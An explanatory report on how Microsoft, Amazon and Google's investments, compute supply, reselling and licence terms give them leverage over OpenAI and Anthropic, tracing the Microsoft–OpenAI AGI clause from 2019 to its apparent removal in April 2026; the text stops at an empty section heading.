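# The leverage of Microsoft, Amazon and Google over OpenAI and Anthropic

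## How Microsoft, Amazon and Google became investors in OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale and rent out the computers in them. Since 2019 they have invested tens of billions of dollars in the two labs. They also rent computing power to the labs, sell the labs' models to their own customers, and train rival models. Whether this lets them steer the labs' decisions matters beyond business because published takeover scenarios, detailed stories of how AI systems or the people using them could seize control, often depend on a choice a lab makes. A lab that relies on someone else's data centers may not be free to make that choice alone.

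### Why a lab turns to a cloud company

A lab needs compute, meaning chips and data center capacity, both to train a model and to answer every question users put to it. Training alone occupies many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Suppliers want firm orders before they build, so a lab commits to much of the spending before it knows what its sales will be.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and faced this problem within two years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its former chief scientist, testified about it in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. He said that after an OpenAI program beat an elite human player at a video game in August 2017, the founders concluded that they would "need a big computer" to get further, Piedmont Exedra reported. They discussed forming a for-profit company, among other ways to get one. Musk, also a co-founder, insisted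 on control and most of the economic interest, and left the board in early 2018 when the founders could not agree. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which signed the first contracts with Microsoft.

The sums involved are now far larger than the cost of that first computer. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion. The company still made an operating loss, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, because it had bought about $5 billion of compute at short notice. Its compute commitments stood at $895.4 billion, roughly thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at about $1.2 trillion, spread over Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and several other suppliers. It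 projects that OpenAI's committed spending on compute will rise from $15 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2028, more than its projected revenue for that year. Neither lab can cover such commitments from present sales. According to Fortune (2026), this is partly why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called a stock market listing the "most likely path".

The cloud companies could supply computing power as well as money, which few other investors could do, and they had their own reasons to offer both. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the same trial that the relationship began with discounted computing, from which Microsoft hoped for a marketing benefit. He added that other potential investors had passed on OpenAI, Quartz reported. By the time Microsoft made its large investments, Nadella said, access to OpenAI's technology had become central to its willingness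 to pay.

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found similar reasoning in internal documents on the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships, which they obtained using the agency's legal powers. One cloud company had written that it might miss the chance to develop know-how it needed if it waited for its own models to mature, and that it would learn faster through a partnership. Another called what it learned from its partner a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure." Such knowledge is valuable to a company deciding which chips and data centers to build, even if its shares in the partner become worthless.

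### The investments, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Nadella described each deal as having an investment half and a technology half. Besides the cash, OpenAI got custom-built supercomputers and cloud services. Microsoft got a license to build products on OpenAI's technology, payments for its Azure cloud, a share of profits and a return on its equity.

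Amazon and Google both first invested in Anthropic in 2023. Amazon began that summer or autumn with convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares under stated conditions, and had invested $8 billion by the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google held roughly 14% of the company by June 2026, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026).

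For about two years the sides were fairly clear, with Microsoft behind OpenAI and Amazon and Google behind Anthropic. That ended in November 2025, when Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic alongside $10 billion from the chip designer Nvidia. Three months later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, of which Amazon was to provide $50 billion, and listed the company's needs as "compute, distribution, and capital." OpenAI could raise this much because its recapitalization in October 2025 had replaced capped profit interests with ordinary shares.

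The round closed in March 2026 at $122 billion and valued OpenAI at about $852 billion, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a participant. Microsoft cannot have added much, because its total funding commitments to OpenAI were still $13.0 billion at the end of June, the same as its three earlier deals combined. Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

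Amazon and Google meanwhile increased their investments in Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and committed up to $20 billion more over time. It invested at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, although other investors had by then offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Google committed up to $40 billion the same month, with $10 billion to be invested immediately and the rest if Anthropic met certain milestones.

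### How the investment returns as cloud spending

Much of this money returns to the investor. The hyperscaler buys a stake, and the lab uses the cash to rent the hyperscaler's computers, so the hyperscaler records revenue and still owns the stake. The FTC's staff found that in all three partnerships they studied, the lab had promised to spend a set, significant amount of the investment on the investor's cloud. A dollar invested this way costs the investor less than a dollar, because it ultimately bears only the expense of running the machines.

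Much more money now flows from OpenAI and Anthropic to their investors than in the other direction. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 30, 2026, while Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, between May 2026 and April 2036. In its filing for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments. That is about twice the $11.9 billion it had actually paid into OpenAI since 2019. In recorded testimony played at the trial, a Microsoft executive put the total collected from the relationship at only about $9.5 billion, but the recording may predate the filing, or the figure may cover fewer kinds of revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft another $10 billion in the quarter to September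 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

"Circular financing" describes only part of this arrangement, because the investments from Microsoft, Amazon and Google are too small to cover most of the labs' cloud bills. The labs pay the rest with money from customers and from investors that don't sell them cloud computing, such as the Japanese group SoftBank.

### Four roles at once

In a 2026 filing quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Supplying Anthropic matters more to their leverage than buying from it, so the four most relevant roles are shareholder, supplier, reseller and competitor.

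The three companies gain as shareholders when a lab's value rises and as suppliers when it uses more compute. The industry measures such large amounts of compute in gigawatts of electrical power, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic has agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and the chip company Broadcom for another five, according to its May 2026 funding announcement, published by the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026). OpenAI has committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, starting in 2027, according to Amazon's first-quarter 2026 results announcement.

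Microsoft, Amazon and Google resell the labs' models to business customers, who can rent them through the same account they use for other cloud services. Claude is available on all three clouds. Microsoft's service, Foundry, offers more than 11,000 models, including OpenAI's. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) mentions both that catalog and the launch of MAI-1 preview, the first foundation model Microsoft trained entirely in-house. Google and Amazon also train their own models, so all three companies compete with the labs they finance.

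These roles conflict. A hyperscaler that withheld chips from a lab might help its own models, but it would reduce the value of its stake and lose one of its largest customers. One therefore cannot infer a company's intentions from the size of its stake. The combination of roles also varies by company and lab. Google has no reported stake in OpenAI, for instance, whereas Amazon now invests in and supplies both labs.

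### Four channels of leverage

Leverage here means the ability to change another party's decision by granting, withholding or setting the price of something it needs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have four main ways to use it.

Compute supply is the most obvious source of leverage. A supplier can deliver late, charge more or serve another customer first, and a lab cannot quickly switch suppliers. The FTC's staff pointed to long migration times between specialized chips and to contract terms that restrict a lab's dealings with other cloud providers. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of what compute costs at short notice, and shows that a lab with enough revenue can get some.

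Investment terms include the share price, the votes attached to the shares and the conditions on future payments. For example, Anthropic receives Google's $30 billion only if it reaches the milestones. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock in Anthropic, which gives them a claim on the company's value but no say in electing directors, so any influence they have must come from other sources.

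Rights to the technology are a third channel of leverage. An investor with a license to a lab's models can keep using them even if the lab dislikes how it uses them. The best-known terms of this kind were in Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI. They included the AGI clause, which until April 2026 made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. Nadella also testified about a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting the technology's commercial use.

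Distribution has been the fastest-growing channel, at least for Anthropic. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The marketplaces bill customers, take a fee and pass the rest on to Anthropic. A cloud company that promoted its own model ahead of Claude could hurt Anthropic without ending any contract, though it would give up fees.

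### Three grades of power, and a test

These channels might give an investor any of three degrees of power over a lab's decisions, such as a decision to stop training its next model for six months because of a worrying safety result. The word "influence" is too vague to distinguish them.

The strongest form of leverage an investor can have over a lab's decision is the power to block it, so that the lab cannot go ahead without the investor's consent or cooperation. A weaker form is the power to make the decision more expensive. Anthropic's minimum commitment to AWS averages $11 billion a year, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic paused training for six months, it would still have to pay for the chips it had meant to train on, although it could use some of them to serve customers. This would be true even if nobody at Amazon objected to the pause or knew the reason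 for it.

The weakest form of leverage is learning about a decision early. Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and the FTC's staff found that cloud partners could receive models, development methods, chip plans and revenue figures that outsiders could not. This knowledge gives an investor time to use any other power it has or to prepare a competing product, but doesn't by itself let the investor block a decision.

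Leverage of any grade is decisive only if the lab would have decided differently without the investor. To test this, one can compare the lab with a hypothetical one that has the same resources from a backer with no wishes of its own. If one also took away Microsoft's money and computers, nearly everything OpenAI has done since 2019 would have been different, so the comparison would not show whether Microsoft's wishes affected a particular decision.

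OpenAI's move toward a for-profit structure shows how the test works. Sutskever testified that the founders were already discussing such a structure in 2017, before Microsoft had invested anything. They were pushed toward it by the need for compute, and would probably have made the same move with another backer. So Microsoft's leverage was probably not decisive in that case, although its money paid for what followed. The test is harder to apply when a lab drops a plan because it expects an investor to object. This is real leverage, but it may leave no written record, so counting open disputes will tend to understate the investors' power.

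### Who holds what in December 2026

The table shows the latest reported stakes, which date from different times. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were projected just before its stock market listing in November, assuming a price of $74 a share, so the final price will have changed them somewhat. The table includes SoftBank for scale. It finished paying in a further $30 billion to OpenAI in October, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on SoftBank's results.

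Microsoft, Amazon and Google do not formally control OpenAI or Anthropic. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. It held OpenAI equity and share rights worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Control of Anthropic is divided between a company that its co-founders own and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed to list its shares.

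| Holder | Lab | Latest reported stake or power | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 25% | June 30, 2026 | Microsoft |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Roughly 5%, for $50 billion | July 31, 2026 | Insider Monkey |
| Google | OpenAI | None reported | – | – |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13%, for $64.6 billion | November 10, 2026 | 新浪网 |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | Control; equity and share rights worth about $167 billion | December 31, 2025 | EconoTimes |
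| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% (projected), generally without votes | November 18, 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% (projected), generally without votes | November 18, 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion committed | November 2025 | Nolan |
| Co-founders' company | Anthropic | 50.1% of general voting power, no economic claim | October 26, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | Elects a majority of the board, no economic claim | October 26, 2026 | Anthropic |

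## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2019 to 2026

For most of the partnership, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most paid work better than people do. This unusual exclusion, the AGI clause, gave OpenAI, the smaller and poorer partner, possible leverage over its investor. The companies rewrote the clause at least three times, in 2023, October 2025 and April 2026, and each revision reduced OpenAI's power to use it.

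### The original exclusion

OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019. OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from that phrase through OpenAI's later announcements.

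Microsoft's license covered "pre-AGI" technology, so the 2019 agreement had to define AGI. The 36-page document, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording is almost the same as in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which states its mission. OpenAI's board decided whether a system met the definition. If the board found that one did, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

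This meant that OpenAI's own board decided a question in which OpenAI had a great deal at stake. Few investors would accept such a term if they thought it would ever matter. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that OpenAI insisted on it. Microsoft's executives had few reservations, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, The Information reported. Internal emails fit that account. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year before the two companies discussed a larger deal in January 2018, and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI," according to court filings that GeekWire examined. Microsoft gave up almost nothing by accepting the exclusion in 2019, and the term let OpenAI, then still a nonprofit with a new commercial arm, take a large company's money and still say that it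 was not selling AGI.

### The profit test of 2023

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a threshold called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits that investors could claim, even if it had not yet earned them. This maximum was a definite sum because OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time. But Microsoft had to approve how the board made this determination, The Decoder reported.

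It is unclear how high the threshold was. The often-quoted figure of $100 billion comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and it covers the maximum profits of its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Microsoft's own target was $92 billion, according to planning documents from early 2023 described in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every investor's target, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). If the test counted all investors, the threshold was nearly three times the figure given in most accounts.

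Microsoft's target also grew by 20% a year from 2025, on top of an adjustment for inflation. Even without inflation, one increase takes $92 billion to about $110 billion, and four take it to about $191 billion. If the test followed the target, OpenAI had to raise its expected profits by a fifth every year just to stay the same distance from "Sufficient AGI".

The financial test still required a forecast, even though a sum of money looks easier to check than "most economically valuable work". Someone had to estimate what customers would pay for a new system, how soon competitors would match it and what it would cost to run. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Microsoft could reject a forecasting method that made the test too easy to meet, and this approval right moved much of the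 power over the clause from OpenAI's board to Microsoft.

Accounts conflict on what Microsoft still stood to lose under the clause after 2023. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, said in court that the 2023 agreement had already extended Microsoft's access to AGI, Luciano-Adams reported. A source had similarly told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. But Piedmont Exedra's report on the same day in court dated Microsoft's rights to AGI to the 2025 restructuring. The later date fits Microsoft's behavior better, because by June 2025 it was pressing OpenAI to drop the clause, which it would have had little reason to do if it had nothing left to lose. The 2023 agreement may have let Microsoft keep a system that met the Charter's definition until the system also met the profit test, which would make both accounts partly right, but no published text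 confirms this.

### The dispute of 2025 and the expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its recapitalization. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its license beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to drop the clause, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). The chief executives also disagreed about how close AGI was. Altman suggested that it was near, while Nadella spoke of "AGI hype" and argued that the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy. One compromise under discussion would have kept the clause but replaced AGI with artificial superintelligence, a more capable kind of system, so that the clause would apply later.

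Microsoft's contract reportedly barred it from developing AGI of its own until 2030, which made the clause a greater risk to the company. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2027, for example, Microsoft might have lost access to the new system and been unable to build a substitute for another three years, unless the declaration also lifted the ban. Nadella said at the trial that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and had taken on a "massive dependency", GeekWire reported.

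The agreement of October 28, 2025 kept the clause but removed most of its effect. OpenAI (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The ban on Microsoft's own AGI work also ended, but if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration, it had to stay under a computing limit. OpenAI described that limit as far above what the leading models of the time required.

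The companies did not say who would appoint the experts, how many there would be, what evidence they would see or whether either side could appeal. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the definition the panel would apply was also unclear. OpenAI would have faced a very different obstacle if Microsoft had appointed half the panel than if OpenAI had chosen all of it. The panel's job would also have depended heavily on whether it had to apply the profit test or the Charter's definition.

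### Which rights ended at AGI and which did not

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's license would have stopped being exclusive once the panel verified AGI. So would its right to host OpenAI's API, the service other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software. OpenAI would have stopped owing Microsoft a share of revenue, reported at about 20%. Microsoft would also have lost its license to OpenAI's research, the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. The research license was to end in 2030 even if nobody had declared AGI by then.

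Microsoft's shares in OpenAI did not depend on AGI, and after October 2025 neither did its license to the models. The companies' definition of research excluded a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the code for running and adjusting it, which together are enough to operate and adapt the model. If the panel had verified AGI in 2027, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's training methods that year but could have kept using the models until 2032. Without a declaration, it would have lost the research in 2030 and the models in 2032.

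The October terms made an exception for models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, which counted as research. After a verified declaration of AGI, OpenAI could therefore have kept its most capable system from Microsoft by not releasing it. This exception was the part of the October terms closest to the original clause's purpose, and commentators mostly overlooked it.

Microsoft had the right to see OpenAI's research, but OpenAI shared information selectively. As a result, Microsoft's teams found it hard to understand techniques such as "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI efforts, had reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations to share technology. OpenAI therefore had some practical control over what reached Microsoft, with or without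 an AGI declaration.

### The statement of February 2026 and the removal in April

On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced Amazon's investment, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the investment did not change their own agreement. "AGI definition and processes are unchanged," they wrote (OpenAI, 2026). They did not give the definition, which could have been the Charter's wording, the profit test or some later text.

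Two months after that reassurance, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but without exclusivity. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are capped at a fixed total and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

OpenAI's announcement did not mention AGI, so the removal of the clause is partly an inference. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) did the same, treating the phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* simply reports that the clause is gone. The deal's other terms support this inference. Microsoft's exclusive rights, which would have ended at AGI, ended immediately.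 The revenue share now has an end date and a cap, so a declaration of AGI could not shorten it.

Only the status of the research license remains unclear. OpenAI's April summary covers models and products but not research methods. Microsoft may have given up its access to those methods, or it may still have access until 2030 or a verified declaration of AGI, as in the October terms. If it still has access, the panel might still have to decide whether to verify a declaration.

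According to The Information, the immediate reason for the new agreement was a dispute over cloud sales that had little to do with AGI. OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally over several weeks. The companies seem to have removed the AGI clause while settling that dispute.

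| Version | What triggered the clause | Who judged | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | All rights to AGI |
| 2023 | "Sufficient AGI": the ability to generate investors' maximum profits, reported as about $100 billion | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approved | Its exclusive rights and, by most accounts, access to later technology |
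| October 2025 | AGI, under a definition the companies did not publish | OpenAI, then an independent expert panel | Exclusivity, the revenue share and research methods, but not models through 2032 |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 27, 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nothing announced; the position on research methods is unclear |

The 2019 contract is public, but most of what outsiders know about the later versions comes from company summaries, trial testimony and press reports on confidential documents. A summary of a few bullet points leaves out the provisions that would have mattered most in a dispute, such as whether Microsoft could have kept using a disputed model while a court or the panel considered the matter, and whether it had to withdraw products customers already had. Even the complete contracts would not show whether Altman ever privately threatened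 to declare AGI, or whether Microsoft conceded something because it feared that he might.

### How a threat to declare AGI would have worked

OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract. If the clause gave it power, the power came from the possibility that it would. Under the earlier versions, the threat would have worked roughly like this:

1. OpenAI trains a system far better than its last one, and its board is in a position to find that the system meets the contract's definition.
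2. If the board does so, Microsoft loses its rights to that system and to later ones, and has to make do with the older models.
3. Customers who want the better system leave Microsoft's products, such as its Copilot assistants, for OpenAI's own products or those of a new partner.
4. Microsoft sees this coming and offers OpenAI better terms before the board votes.

OpenAI would do best if it never had to declare AGI, since it could make the threat repeatedly but carry it out only once. The threat also didn't have to be very likely to succeed to give OpenAI leverage. Suppose Microsoft valued its rights to post-AGI technology at *V*, and put the probability of a declaration that would survive a legal challenge at *p*. It should then have been willing to give up as much as *p* × *V* to remove the clause. If *V* were $100 billion and *p* only 5%, that would be $5 billion. These numbers are illustrative,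 but a small chance of such a large loss explains how a clause that "everyone laughed at" in 2019 could hold up one of the largest corporate restructurings in the industry six years later.

### How credible the threat was

The vague definition strengthened OpenAI's threat to declare AGI, because Microsoft could not be sure that the board wouldn't find that some system qualified. But it would also have made such a finding hard to defend. OpenAI would have had to show that the system outperformed people at "most" valuable work, with no agreed list of that work and no agreed way to measure it. Microsoft could also have cited remarks by OpenAI's own leaders in court. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. A few months later, according to The Decoder, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and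 said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, Microsoft would almost certainly have challenged the finding in court, because tens of billions of dollars would have depended on it. Investors have no such option in a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine, quoted by Willison, in which OpenAI pays them their capped return, says "bye" and leaves them with "no legal recourse". The court would have had to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, a question that even AI experts struggle with, as The Information observed during the Musk trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could keep most of that question out of Musk's case because that case was about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, but a judge hearing Microsoft's challenge could not have done so. During the suit, OpenAI would have had to raise money from investors who did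 not know which company owned the rights to its best product.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's computers. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in early 2026 that it had "relied on a single compute provider" three years before. Declaring AGI then would have meant a fight with the company that ran ChatGPT's servers. Even if Microsoft kept to its existing cloud contracts, it could have declined to build the extra capacity OpenAI wanted. By 2025 OpenAI depended on Microsoft less because it had signed up other suppliers, so its threat to declare AGI was becoming more believable in this respect. That may be one reason Microsoft pushed so hard to remove the clause that year, and not earlier.

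Microsoft could in turn threaten to withhold its approval of the recapitalization. GeekWire found in the court filings that SoftBank had made a large investment conditional on OpenAI's completing the change by the end of 2025, so a delay of a few months could have cost OpenAI that money. Microsoft would have kept its existing rights to revenue and profits if the talks failed. Its threat was also simpler to carry out than OpenAI's, which required a breakthrough, a board vote and probably a victory in court.

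Microsoft approved the recapitalization and gave up some control over where OpenAI bought its computing power, and in return it got rights to post-AGI models. Because the companies settled everything in one package, it is impossible to say how much of what OpenAI received was in exchange for weakening the AGI clause. But Microsoft had asked for the clause to be removed and only got it weakened, so OpenAI must have gained some leverage from its threat.

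Once the panel had to verify a declaration of AGI, OpenAI could no longer trigger the clause alone. It still had a reason to try, because a verified declaration would have ended the revenue share. OpenAI's revenue was above $20 billion in 2025, so a 20% share could have come to about $4 billion a year, depending on which sales counted. But the threat to declare AGI was much weaker once outside experts had to agree, especially since Microsoft would keep the models whatever they concluded.

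### Two readings of the removal

The clause can be seen as a safeguard whose removal was a loss. The Decoder reports that it was originally meant to keep technology that could change the world from ending up solely in the hands of one profit-driven company. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* similarly describes it as a way to prevent the commercial exploitation or abuse of emerging AI capabilities. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when a system had become too important to treat as an ordinary product, and Microsoft's claim on it would then end. No published term does that now, and Microsoft's license covers OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become. The only related commitment is the October promise of "appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies have never explained and did not repeat in April.

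On the other view, the companies removed a term that could not have worked and that OpenAI valued mainly for what it could get in exchange. The profit test is good evidence for this. A system that could help someone build a biological weapon might earn very little, while a harmless one that did the world's accounting might earn $100 billion. Parties who wanted to keep dangerous systems away from an investor would not have chosen expected profit as the trigger. The test measures whether the investors have been promised enough, so it is a way to end a financial arrangement. The clause also restrained only Microsoft. It did not stop OpenAI from selling AGI to anyone else or becoming more profit-driven.

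The two views mostly describe different years. The 2019 clause was a real, if untested, safeguard because OpenAI insisted on it, OpenAI's own board decided whether AGI had been reached, and the definition of AGI came from the company's mission. By 2023 Microsoft had a say in how the board made that decision, and the decision depended on money. From then on, the second view fits the evidence better.

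Both views tend to put too much weight on April 2026. If the clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems from an investor, OpenAI gave up most of that protection in October 2025, when it licensed post-AGI models to Microsoft. The April agreement served part of the original purpose, since Microsoft lost its exclusive rights and OpenAI no longer had to reach AGI before it could license the same technology to others. In April OpenAI gave up what was left of a threat that the panel had already made hard to use, and in return it gained the freedom to sell through Amazon, which was worth money immediately.

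## What Microsoft gave up and kept in 2025 and 2026

The AGI clause was one term in a larger bargain. At the start of 2025, OpenAI still needed Microsoft's agreement on where it bought computing power, where it sold access to its models and how it structured the company. By the end of April 2026, Microsoft had given up most of this control. It got something in return for each concession, but seems to have received less for the later ones.

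### From exclusivity to first refusal

OpenAI, Oracle and other partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, on January 21, 2025. The same day Microsoft, which had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier for several years, replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could now seek capacity from other suppliers, but it had to give Microsoft the chance to provide it first. GeekWire reported that this cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. In return OpenAI made a "new, large Azure commitment". Microsoft did not disclose the size of the commitment.

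A right of first refusal discourages rival suppliers, who may spend months planning a data center only to see Microsoft take the order. But the right is worth little to a company that doesn't want to build everything its customer asks for. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that by that summer OpenAI had also agreed to run services on Google's cloud. Microsoft was presumably already letting other suppliers take some of the business.

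The rest of the contract still ran through 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, each company paid the other a share of certain revenue, and OpenAI could offer its API only on Azure.

### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors in that arm held capped claims on its future profit, and Microsoft's claim was among the largest. To swap Microsoft's claim for shares, OpenAI had to agree with Microsoft on how many shares it was worth. The 2019 partnership had also limited OpenAI's ability to raise capital, Fortune reported, and only a new agreement could lift that limit.

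The swap had no obvious formula. Suppose Microsoft's claim stopped at $92 billion, its target in early 2023. If OpenAI earned $200 billion in total, the claim would come to 46% of the profit, but if OpenAI earned $2 trillion, it would come to less than 5%. This sketch ignores the yearly increases in Microsoft's target and the order in which investors were to receive their money, but it helps explain why the two companies started so far apart. They discussed a stake for Microsoft of between 20% and 49%, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement*, which relays a Financial Times report.

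Delaying OpenAI's recapitalization was much more expensive for OpenAI than for Microsoft. On March 31, 2025, SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. The first payment was $10 billion. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, the second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed its recapitalization by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances early 2026. Otherwise it would shrink to $10 billion, reducing the total to $20 billion. Half of the largest sum OpenAI had yet tried to raise therefore depended on a recapitalization that Microsoft could delay.

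### The threats of June 2025

After months of talks the two companies had not agreed on the details, and within three days in June newspapers reported a threat from each side. Business Day (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI's executives had considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior. They might ask federal regulators to review the contract for antitrust violations and run a public campaign. Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* quotes the Journal's report that the executives saw this as a "nuclear option". It also reports that Microsoft wanted a larger stake than OpenAI was willing to give. Another dispute concerned OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, a coding start-up.

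Microsoft was meanwhile prepared to abandon its talks with OpenAI, and had considered pausing them if the two companies could not agree on matters such as the size of Microsoft's stake, according to Reuters' *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025). It would then rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030.

Both stories came from unnamed people familiar with the talks. Such a threat only works if the other side hears of it, so the leaks may have been part of the bargaining.

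Microsoft's threat was easier to carry out than OpenAI's, because Microsoft only had to do nothing. An antitrust review would probably have taken longer than the six months OpenAI had left, and no regulator could have ordered Microsoft to accept a particular number of shares. OpenAI would also have been accusing the company that ran most of its computers. But a complaint could have hurt Microsoft beyond the restructuring, since regulators might have challenged the exclusive terms in the contract or investigated how Microsoft sells cloud services generally. Microsoft seems to have had some reason to care about this. When it gave up its remaining exclusivity in 2026, Wes Miller, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, said the change should "help distract regulators" worried about lock-in, Foley reported. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever filed a complaint.

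### The October 2025 settlement

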